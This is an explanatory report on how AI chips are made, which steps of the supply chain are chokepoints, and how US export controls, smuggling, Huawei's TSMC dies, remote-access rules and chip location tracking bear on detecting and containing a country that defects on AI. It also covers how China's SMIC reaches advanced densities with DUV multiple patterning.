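# The spread of advanced chipmaking, and whether states can still detect and contain a country that defects on AI

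## How AI chips are made and who controls each step

An AI chip is a processor for training or running artificial intelligence models, together with the memory and packaging it needs to work. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first designed for computer graphics that does many calculations at once. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) handle a narrower range of operations. AI developers install tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres, the largest of which use as much power as a small city.

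A government can try to limit what another country does with AI by controlling its access to chips. Since 2022, the United States has used export controls to restrict the sale to China of AI chips and the machines that make them. Proposed compute treaties, international agreements to limit or monitor large amounts of AI computing power, would have inspectors track chips from the factory onwards. Both approaches rely on chokepoints, which are production steps that so few firms can perform that whoever controls those firms can deny the product to everyone else.

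### Design, silicon and wafers

Engineers begin by describing what a circuit should do, and electronic design automation software converts the description into a physical layout. They design for one process node, or generation of chipmaking. The industry names nodes in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm), and a smaller number means denser circuits, though the number no longer measures any particular feature. A leading design takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Chips designed by Nvidia provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and chips designed by Google and Amazon provide most of the rest, according to Epoch AI data in *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026). American firms held 96% of the market for design software in about 2021, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*.

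Chips start as quartz. Smelters remove the oxygen to leave silicon metal, which is 98 to 99.5% pure, and refiners turn the metal into polysilicon. Solar panels need polysilicon that is about 99.9999999% pure, and chips need three more nines (Rubin, 2025, *China Plans to Dominate a Key Semiconductor Material*). Chinese firms dominate the solar grade but not yet the chip grade. Solar panels take at least 95% of all polysilicon, and refiners need that volume to survive, so very cheap Chinese solar material also puts pressure on the companies that supply chipmakers. The German company Wacker ranks only three producers of chip-grade polysilicon in its *Annual Report 2025*, with itself first.

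Wafer makers melt the polysilicon, form it into ingots and slice these into discs, usually 300 mm across for advanced chips. The whole electronics industry depends on wafers, but the wafer business is small. SEMI (2026), a trade association, put world wafer revenue at $11.4 billion in 2025. Siltronic's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) estimates that five firms meet roughly 75% of demand. Rubin's approximate shares imply about 95% for the same five, but his figures add up to more than 100%, so the lower number is probably more reliable.

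### Printing the circuits

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on a silicon wafer in layers. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film. The fab adds a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and a lithography machine shines ultraviolet light onto it through a photomask, which works like a stencil for that layer. Developing the photoresist opens gaps in it, and an etching tool cuts away the film beneath them. The fab then washes off the photoresist, implants traces of other elements to change how the silicon conducts, polishes the surface flat and starts on the next layer.

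Making an AI chip takes hundreds of steps, and a contaminant at any of them can ruin the chip. Yield is the share of chips that work. If a wafer carries 60 chips and 45 work, the yield is 75%. A fab with poor yield can still make AI chips, but it uses more wafers and machine time for each good one.

Newcomers have found lithography the hardest step to copy. Most chips need only deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a much shorter wavelength and print finer patterns in a single exposure, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that makes them. ASML sold 327 lithography systems of all types in 2025, including 27 second-hand ones (ASML, 2026), which is few enough for an outsider to keep a list. A rival would have to reproduce both the machines and much of ASML's supplier network, which the company's *Strategic report* puts at 5,100 suppliers. The market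 for other chipmaking tools is less concentrated. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, finds that American and Japanese firms mostly lead it and Chinese firms are gaining.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90% of the world's advanced-node wafers, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. Current AI chips are made at the 3 to 5 nm nodes. Counterpoint Research's lower figure of 75% for the third quarter of 2026 is TSMC's share of contract chipmaking at all nodes, including the old ones used for cars and household appliances. Competition at the most advanced node has increased, and Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm chips on the market in early 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

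Where fabs are located matters as much as who owns them, because a government can inspect or close only the fabs on its own territory. According to the Federal Reserve (2025), Taiwan had 52% of world capacity at 5 nm and below in late 2023, South Korea had 18%, the United States had 15% and China had none. China already had 18% of world capacity at the 6 to 27 nm nodes.

### Memory, packaging and servers

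AI processors need data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up delivery by stacking memory chips, connecting them vertically through the silicon, and placing the stacks beside the processor. It has become the most expensive part of the product. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025, memory made up 63% of component cost across the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, while the processor dies made up about 13%.

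Machines cut the finished wafer into individual chips, or dies, and test them. The dies that pass go to advanced packaging, which joins processor dies and memory so closely that they work as one chip. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. According to industry estimates used by Epoch AI, TSMC's CoWoS capacity was at most 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and at least 65,000 two years later. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, reports a target of 125,000. Packaging limited AI chip output most until early 2025, when memory became the tightest constraint. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

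After final tests at extreme temperatures and voltages, the chips go onto circuit boards, the boards into servers and the servers into racks. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, both Taiwanese, do much of this assembly. It requires far less specialised equipment than any earlier step, which makes it a poor chokepoint.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Leading suppliers | Source and date |
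|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refining | Silicon metal | Chip-grade polysilicon | Wacker (Germany), Hemlock (US), Tokuyama (Japan) | Wacker, 2025 |
| Wafer making | Polysilicon | Blank wafers | Shin-Etsu about 30%, SUMCO 26% (both Japan), GlobalWafers 15% (Taiwan) | Rubin, 2024 |
| Deposition tools | Wafer, gases, metals | Wafer with a new film | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | CSET, 2024 |
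| Lithography tools | Wafer with photoresist, photomask | Wafer with a pattern | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | CSET, 2024 |
| Dry etching tools | Wafer with a pattern | Wafer with the pattern cut in | US 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | CSET, 2024 |
| Contract chipmaking, all nodes | Blank wafers, designs | Wafers full of chips | TSMC 75% (Taiwan), Samsung 6% (South Korea), SMIC 5% (China) | Counterpoint Research, Q3 2026 |
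| HBM | Memory dies | Memory stacks | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% (both South Korea), Micron 18% (US) | Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, Q2 2026 |
| Advanced packaging | Processor dies, HBM | Complete AI chip | TSMC | Epoch AI, 2026 |

Finished chips vary greatly in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. A TPUv7's peak rate is about 2.3 times that of an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. These rates come from specifications, and performance in use can differ. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the world's stock had passed 15 million H100e by January 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the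 AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of about 1.7 million H100e in use by OpenAI at the end of 2025. It also says that one million H100e would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4.

### Seeing production and denying it

This concentration lets outsiders track production. Inspectors have only a few sites to visit, and analysts without access can estimate output from company accounts, as Epoch AI does. Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Inspectors inside the factories would also have early warning, because Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the processor dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and that packaging takes place about eight weeks before.

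Concentration among suppliers also lets other countries keep a state from producing chips. If every firm that can supply a machine or component is subject to a government that forbids the sale, the buyer has no other source. Blocking production takes more than one government, because the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each have authority over something the others cannot readily replace.

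Some steps in chipmaking are more useful than others for detecting and containing a country that defects. Epoch AI found that the four big American designers took over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. The remaining wafers went into phones, computers and networking equipment. A large HBM order is therefore strong evidence of AI chip production, whereas a new 5 nm production line could be making chips for these other products. A ban on HBM sales would also do less damage to other industries than a ban on advanced processor wafers.

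Outsiders can detect a chip factory and still fail to keep its chips from a buyer. To detect the factory, they need only observe it or obtain its records, but to deny the buyer chips, they need every capable supplier to refuse. A single supplier that sells is enough to defeat them, however closely they watch it. Detection can also fail where denial is still possible. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner. Governments can refuse to sell the holders more chips, but they do not know where the existing ones are.

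Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the amount of computing needed to break an agreement falls, control over chip production would last longer than the ability to find existing chips. Only a handful of fabs, packaging plants, HBM producers and EUV suppliers exist, so governments could halt production altogether in the worst case, and nobody can currently build a secret fab capable of making frontier AI chips. Existing chips become harder to find as fewer are needed, because the buildings that house them get smaller and begin to look like any other building. Secret fabs would still be comparatively easy to find at that point.

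This is persuasive if the important factories are in countries that have joined the agreement. However, the paper assesses only technical feasibility, not sovereignty. Its regime halts production at any fab that inspectors cannot track. A member state can do this by administrative order, but stopping a fab that belongs to a nuclear-armed rival may require coercion or force. Other states could therefore know exactly where the fab is and still fail to stop it from making chips.

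The key question for policy, then, is when a country could make dangerous amounts of computing power without other states detecting it, or without their being able to stop it if they did. How much is dangerous depends on the compute threshold, the amount of computing above which an agreement forbids or monitors an activity, and depends heavily on which country acquires the ability.

### Where the ability could spread

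China is the main example of a large rival state with its own chip industry, and such a state has little need to hide its fabs if it can supply them itself. China's progress has been uneven. According to CSET, Chinese toolmakers' market share rose from 2% to 7% in deposition and by nine percentage points in dry etching between 2019 and 2024, but they made almost no headway in lithography and held under 1% of the market for the most precise deposition tools. Chinese capability could be greater than these shares suggest, because CSET cautions that market share lags behind innovation, and its data exclude tools that a conglomerate builds for its own use. Counterpoint Research reports that the Chinese firm CXMT's share of the general memory market rose from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026, though CXMT does not yet appear in Counterpoint's ranking for high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

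*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that the Chinese company Huawei's AI chips came to 530,000 H100 equivalents in 2025, up from 180,000 the year before. That is less than a third of what OpenAI alone was using, and it overstates China's independence, because Huawei had relied on processor dies from TSMC and on imported high-bandwidth memory. The US Commerce Department counted 200,000 chips, compared with the roughly 800,000 behind the estimate, but its count may cover only those made entirely within China. Outsiders can still estimate the capacity of individual data centres. In a November 2026 report listed in its *AI data centers*, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest.

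Middle powers have money and some relevant industry but lack most of the chain. A few already control a chokepoint, as the Netherlands does with EUV. If others built up a second source of HBM or advanced packaging, a ban would need their consent too. But a middle power that tried to make AI chips against other countries' wishes would still have to import most of its machines and materials, and the exporters could notice the orders and refuse them.

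Small companies and criminal organisations cannot build an advanced fab, but they can buy, steal or rent finished chips. Building a dangerous system becomes easier for them as the computing it requires falls. Restrictions on chipmaking machines do not affect chips they already hold, so to contain these groups, governments depend on tracking chips after sale and finding the buildings where they run.

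## Export controls on chips and chipmaking tools, and how much gets through

No compute treaty is in force, so the best evidence on whether governments can deny a country AI chips comes from American export controls on China. For four years, these controls have blocked most legal sales of the fastest chips and the machines that make them. But Chinese companies have still obtained much of the computing power that the US government wanted to withhold, through smugglers, front companies and foreign data centres.

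### How the controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules and decides who gets a licence. For chips, its main test is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send China any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Some chips with a lower TPP also need one if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough.

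Under the original October 2022 rule, whether a chip was banned also depended on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed that connection and sold China chips that were otherwise close to the banned ones, and BIS dropped the criterion a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of only about 2,400 but very fast memory. A limit on one kind of performance gives designers a reason to improve another. BIS has since restricted high-bandwidth memory as well.

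BIS also keeps an Entity List of firms that need a licence to receive controlled goods, and it usually refuses to grant one. It added Huawei in 2019. The list works against companies that BIS already knows about, so it is of little use against newly registered ones.

Export controls would achieve little if they covered only goods shipped from the United States, because TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment. Almost every advanced fab uses American tools, so the rule covers almost every advanced chip. In 2020 the United States used it to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

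US controls on chipmaking machines depend more on other governments' cooperation than its controls on chips do. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. It began requiring export licences for the more advanced DUV machines in September 2023 and extended the requirement to more models a year later. Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. American, Dutch and Japanese rules still differ, and some advanced tools that American officials would like to block can still be legally sold to China.

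### Four years of changes

The United States has both tightened and loosened its export controls since 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different licence requirements. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April the Commerce Department had begun requiring a licence to export the H20 to China. By then, Chinese companies had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Washington lifted the restriction in July, and Beijing then restricted imports of the chip.

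In December 2025 President Trump cleared the sale to China of the H200, a much stronger chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation, the one before Blackwell. Under the terms BIS set in January, shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users, sellers had to identify downstream users and prevent unauthorised remote access, and the chips had to pass through an American testing laboratory so that the government could collect a 25% tariff (Tang and Tran, 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*). Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese fabs would make in the year.

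Actual sales were far smaller. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese buyers, but the head of BIS told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Beijing let the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent through in August, but most of each company's allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, without explanation, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 or more per chip, that is fewer than 100,000 chips. Beijing's import policy probably held sales down more than American licensing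 did.

American rules also generally allowed Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad. BIS restricted this on 19 November 2026, with the stated aim of preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Under the rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

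According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in one data centre or across several that work as a unit. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Running for three months at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of the usual estimate for training GPT-4. The rule also covers chips that a data centre already owns and later turns over to such customers. Data centres that were serving them before the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers with American headquarters, and formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule.

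A provider can enforce a threshold like this only if it knows who its customers are. Tang and Tran, writing before the rule appeared, note that Chinese users have rented through intermediaries. They also report that several experts think regulators need to set the threshold about ten times lower if a customer can split a job among ten clusters. BIS partly addresses this by counting linked data centres together, but it does not address unconnected rentals from different providers. To look for these, providers would have to compare the behaviour of many accounts, most of which belong to universities and ordinary businesses.

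One advantage of rented computing for a government that wants to contain another country is that the provider can switch it off. Nobody can do that to a chip already in a Chinese data centre. If the new rule leads Chinese companies to replace rented computing with smuggled or domestic chips, the United States will give up some of its leverage over them. Tang and Tran expect some substitution, but the rule is too recent for anyone to have measured it.

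In early December 2026 Congress was close to passing three further measures in its annual defence bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) identifies them as the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; the Chip Security Act, which would require tracking of exported chips; and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking tools. The MATCH Act would press allies to stop more tool sales. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026) that lawmakers had softened it but it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several important tools that China can now buy. The House had not yet voted when the text came out on 8 December. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got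 a similar measure removed from the defence bill.

### How many chips reach China illegally

Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in China and about as much as the American developer xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's computing power.

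Epoch AI's estimate combines evidence of chips diverted from legal supply chains with evidence of chips resold in China. For diversion, it compiled indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that about 282,000 H100e were diverted or disappeared. It lowered this number to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undiscovered cases. For resale, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. It assumed between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each usually selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who did not use a dealer. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e from the diversion evidence and 700,000 from the resale evidence.

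The estimate of total smuggling depends most on the share that investigators discover. Suppose they know of 150,000 H100e that reached China. The true total is 600,000 if they discover a quarter of all smuggling, 1.5 million if they discover 10%, and under 190,000 if they discover 80%. Epoch AI's median for this share is about 25%, which it supports by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its report gives the range as 10 to 80% in one place and 10 to 60% in another, and there is no direct evidence for either.

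Two of the known cases account for almost 90% of the 282,000 H100 equivalents. In one, prosecutors allege that people connected with the server maker Super Micro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia technology, but the original indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, Bloomberg found that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could account for about 86,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

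Epoch AI treated the Megaspeed and Super Micro cases as separate. But AP's *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) reports that the Justice Department unsealed an updated indictment on 8 December 2026 alleging that Megaspeed took part in the Super Micro scheme. One defendant has pleaded guilty and another not guilty. If the two sets of chips overlap completely, the total across known allegations falls to about 171,000 H100e. The overlap may well be small, because Epoch AI understood that Megaspeed used different suppliers.

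Other researchers have produced similar numbers:

| Estimate, in H100e (90% range) | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI took its assumptions about Chinese sellers largely from the same source. Epoch AI also averaged its two results, which made its final range narrower than the range of either one. The claim that smuggling supplied a substantial part of China's AI computing is still secure, because the publicly alleged cases alone come to about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself.

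Much of this evidence exists because selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and journalists can call them to ask about prices and quantities. A state hiding an AI project would have good reason to shut down such a market. Outsiders would then have to rely on information from the exporting countries, which would often come late. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments, so investigators detect far more chips than they intercept. Treaty inspectors might therefore eventually learn roughly how many chips a country had acquired without having stopped it from acquiring them.

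### Huawei's dies from TSMC

The largest known failure of the controls involved unfinished chips, which Epoch AI's smuggling estimate does not cover. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, but in October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip and found a processor die that TSMC had made. TSMC traced matching dies to orders from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. It stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

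Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million of these dies for Huawei's front companies. Each of Huawei's later 910C chips uses two dies, so this was enough for about a million chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that a total of 466,000 finished chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, although many of those were considerably faster than the 910C.

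All of this production took place at TSMC, the world's most closely watched chip company, in a territory friendly to the United States. TSMC knew how many dies it was making and what they looked like, but it did not know who would receive them. Keeping chips from a barred buyer therefore requires establishing who the customer is and following the dies through packaging, as well as counting a fab's output. In this case, outsiders discovered the problem only after the finished product was on the market.

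BIS responded in January 2025 by requiring fabs and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor die is a restricted AI chip unless the designer is one that BIS trusts or the manufacturer can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways manufacturers can show this, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. These changes should make the same scheme much harder to repeat at TSMC, but they cannot recover the dies that Huawei already has.

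### Tracking chips after export

If governments cannot rely on knowing the buyer, they can try to check where a chip is after the sale. The usual proposal is for a trusted server to send the chip a message and time the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after four milliseconds must have come from within 400 km. A chip can seem farther away than it is by answering slowly, but it cannot seem closer.

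Internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits in queues, so the result is less precise in practice. Tang and Tran report an accuracy of a few hundred miles, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from northern China but can leave a chip's country ambiguous near a border. Nvidia already has software that can indicate which country a chip is in, though apparently only for its Blackwell generation. The checks would mainly help investigators decide where to look first, by identifying chips that have turned up in the wrong country or stopped responding. A chip that stops responding may be in China, or it may be broken or switched off.

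The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory, but its requirements have become looser. The version introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which a Republican congressman offered for the defence bill in June, allowed a year. It also let the department accept periodic inspections, or a trusted American operator's declaration that all its chips were present, instead of electronic checks. The department could keep a register of every exported chip's location and user, and could waive the requirements if they hurt American companies' competitiveness too much.

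Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the Super Micro case supports this concern. Prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived inspectors after the real servers had left for China. Random inspections at short notice would work considerably better and cost little more.

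The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns of the opposite risk, that hackers could exploit a tracking mechanism to locate chips in American military systems, or even to disable them. Huizenga's text partly meets this objection, because it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, any restriction on where a chip will run, or physical changes to the hardware. As a result, the mechanism can only report a diverted chip, which goes on working for whoever has it. The requirement also would not reach most chips already abroad, unless their owners export or transfer them again.

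A cheaper proposal concerns the record of which chips exist. Fabs commonly burn a permanent identifier into each die, which typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the blogger nacicankaya argues that TSMC should commit to its list of identifiers in a way that would expose any later change. TSMC would run each identifier through a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint, then repeatedly combine the fingerprints in pairs and hash each pair until only one fingerprint remained. It would publish that last fingerprint and keep the list secret. If anyone later deleted or altered an entry, the list would no longer produce the published fingerprint.

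The proposal costs almost nothing and is most valuable if TSMC adopts it before a dispute arises, when neither Washington nor Beijing has an obvious reason to falsify the list. Inspectors could later compare the list with the chips they had found and calculate how many were missing. However, nacicankaya's claim that TSMC has a complete list is an inference without documentation. Reading an identifier also requires physical access to the circuit board, and the list would not cover chips from Chinese fabs. The list also would not have prevented Huawei's purchases, since TSMC could have recorded all of those dies correctly but listed the wrong customer for them.

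### Whether controls buy time or speed up self-sufficiency

Supporters of the controls accept that some chips get through but argue that the controls still delay China, because smuggled chips are scarcer, more expensive and harder to maintain than chips bought openly. Critics argue that the controls have pushed China into building its own chip industry, which will eventually make the controls useless. The evidence for a shortage is good. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and buyers would not pay that if domestic chips were an adequate substitute. Huawei would also have had little reason to obtain dies from TSMC if Chinese fabs had been able to make enough of them.

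It is harder to estimate how much this shortage has delayed Chinese AI. Nobody can observe how quickly it would have developed with unlimited chips, and rented computing abroad made up some of the shortfall until November 2026.

The critics can point to the growth of Chinese suppliers since 2019, including the gains in deposition and etching tools that CSET recorded. According to James, domestic chips dominated the Chinese market by the time the first H200s arrived in August 2026. Controls on foreign chips helped give Huawei customers in that market. But some of this growth would have happened anyway, because Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, four years before Washington put Huawei on the Entity List.

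The H20 and the H200 provide a partial test of whether American controls were the main reason for China's policy. The policy did not soften when Washington allowed sales again. Beijing restricted the H20, and it reportedly made some approvals for foreign chips conditional on buying domestic ones in a ratio of 70 to 30. Tang and Tran conclude that H200 sales help China through a shortage without making it more dependent on American technology. This is strong evidence against the idea that selling more chips now would preserve American influence. It does not settle whether the original controls sped China up, because Beijing has reason to prepare for Washington to stop the sales again.

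Controls on tools are easier to defend than controls on chips. A ban on foreign chips sends Chinese buyers to Chinese suppliers, whereas a ban on tools limits how many chips those suppliers can make. Banning chips while still selling the tools would therefore do the most to build up China's chip industry. Gaps between American, Dutch and Japanese rules have produced a mild version of that policy. Tool controls also encourage Chinese firms to develop their own tools, but that takes longer than developing replacement chips, especially in lithography.

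Tang and Tran also argue that each new restriction or monitoring requirement may shorten the period in which China still depends on American suppliers, which is the only period in which the restrictions have force. This argument applies to tools as well as chips, and it is a reason to use the remaining time, for example to negotiate limits while a handful of countries can still enforce them. How much time remains depends largely on what Chinese fabs can make with the machines they already have.

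## Making advanced chips without the restricted machines

China's largest contract chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), has no EUV machines. Its newest process nevertheless packs transistors slightly more tightly than TSMC's 6 nm process, which does use EUV. SMIC prints each of the finest layers in several passes on older DUV machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Tool controls will keep limiting Chinese AI chips until SMIC can make enough of them this way, or until China can build the restricted machines itself.

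### Why lithography is the hardest step to copy

Physics limits how fine a pattern a lithography machine can print:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the width of the cone of light that the lens focuses to a point. A wider cone gives a sharper image. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the photoresist and the angle of the light. It cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure of evenly spaced lines, and fabs reach about 0.28 in production.

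The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. They hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion lithography, which raises the numerical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35. With a k1 of 0.28, the smallest feature is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and ASML's standard EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33, so the same k1 gives 0.28 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 11.5 nm. Fabs rarely push k1 that low with EUV, so a more realistic figure is about 13 nm, roughly a third of the DUV figure.

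EUV lithography is difficult because air and glass absorb the light. The machine therefore has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects about 70% of the light that reaches it, so less than 3% is left after ten mirrors, and the source has to be very powerful. In ASML's machines, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second and turns each one into a plasma that emits EUV light. A commercial machine also has to make more than 10,000 exposures an hour and align each one with the layer below to within a few nanometres.

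Even experienced toolmakers have failed to keep up with ASML. Sterling writes in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* that the Dutch company spent two decades improving the yield and speed of its DUV machines and pushed aside its Japanese competitors Nikon and Canon. The makers of a prototype that prints fine lines must therefore still get it to run quickly and reliably for years. They learn how to do this mostly from customers who use the machine in production.

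### Printing finer lines in several rounds

A fab can place lines closer together than a single exposure allows by making them in several rounds, a technique called multiple patterning. In the simplest version, it prints and etches every second line, then prints the rest in the gaps. The second exposure has to land exactly between the existing lines.

Self-aligned patterning avoids much of that problem. The fab prints a set of temporary lines, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on their sides. It then removes the temporary lines, which leaves two thin walls where each line stood. This doubles the number of lines, and a second round quadruples it. Immersion DUV can print a pitch (the width of one line plus one gap) of about 80 nm in one exposure, so doubling gives about 40 nm and quadrupling could in principle give 20 nm.

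Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut open Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. SMIC makes the chip on N+3, the latest version of its 7 nm technology. The finest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm. Doubling the number of lines would require SMIC to print a 65 nm pitch first, which is too fine for one DUV exposure, so it probably starts at 130 nm and quadruples the number of lines. Doubling is enough for the next two wiring layers, which have pitches of 38 and 40 nm. Wider-pitched layers further up need only one exposure.

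SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 108 million for TSMC's 6 nm process. Its finest wires are closer together than those in Intel's newest laptop processors, where the pitch is 36 nm. But a single dimension is a poor measure of a process, and Ahmad and Wagner calculate that N+3 is 38% less dense overall than the densest version of Intel's process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) also places it well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes, so press reports of "5 nm" Chinese chips are premature.

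Chips of equal density can also differ in efficiency. The Kirin's fastest core draws 4.5 W, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more work on 1 W. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's design and part from SMIC's process. A data centre using less efficient chips needs more electricity for the same amount of computing, which makes it harder to hide.

SMIC could probably reach 5 nm density without EUV machines. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future SMIC process, N+4, could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm process. SMIC would have to shrink the basic circuit blocks and would probably have to use quadruple patterning on two more wiring layers. A later process, N+5, might reach 164 million by moving the power connections to the back of the wafer. Each change is plausible by itself, but combining them would be harder than anything SMIC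 has done. Epoch AI thinks N+4 will probably appear in Huawei's AI chips in late 2028. It expects SMIC to remain in the 5 to 7 nm class until at least 2030, with TSMC's chips about twice as dense throughout.

### What the extra rounds cost

Quadruple patterning adds two rounds of coating and etching to a layer. It also produces continuous stripes, which the fab needs further exposures to cut into separate wires. If a layer takes four DUV exposures where one EUV exposure would do, a DUV machine has to spend four times as long on each wafer. Some companies can make up for this by buying more machines, but SMIC may not be able to replace even the ones it has, so the extra time limits how many chips it can make.

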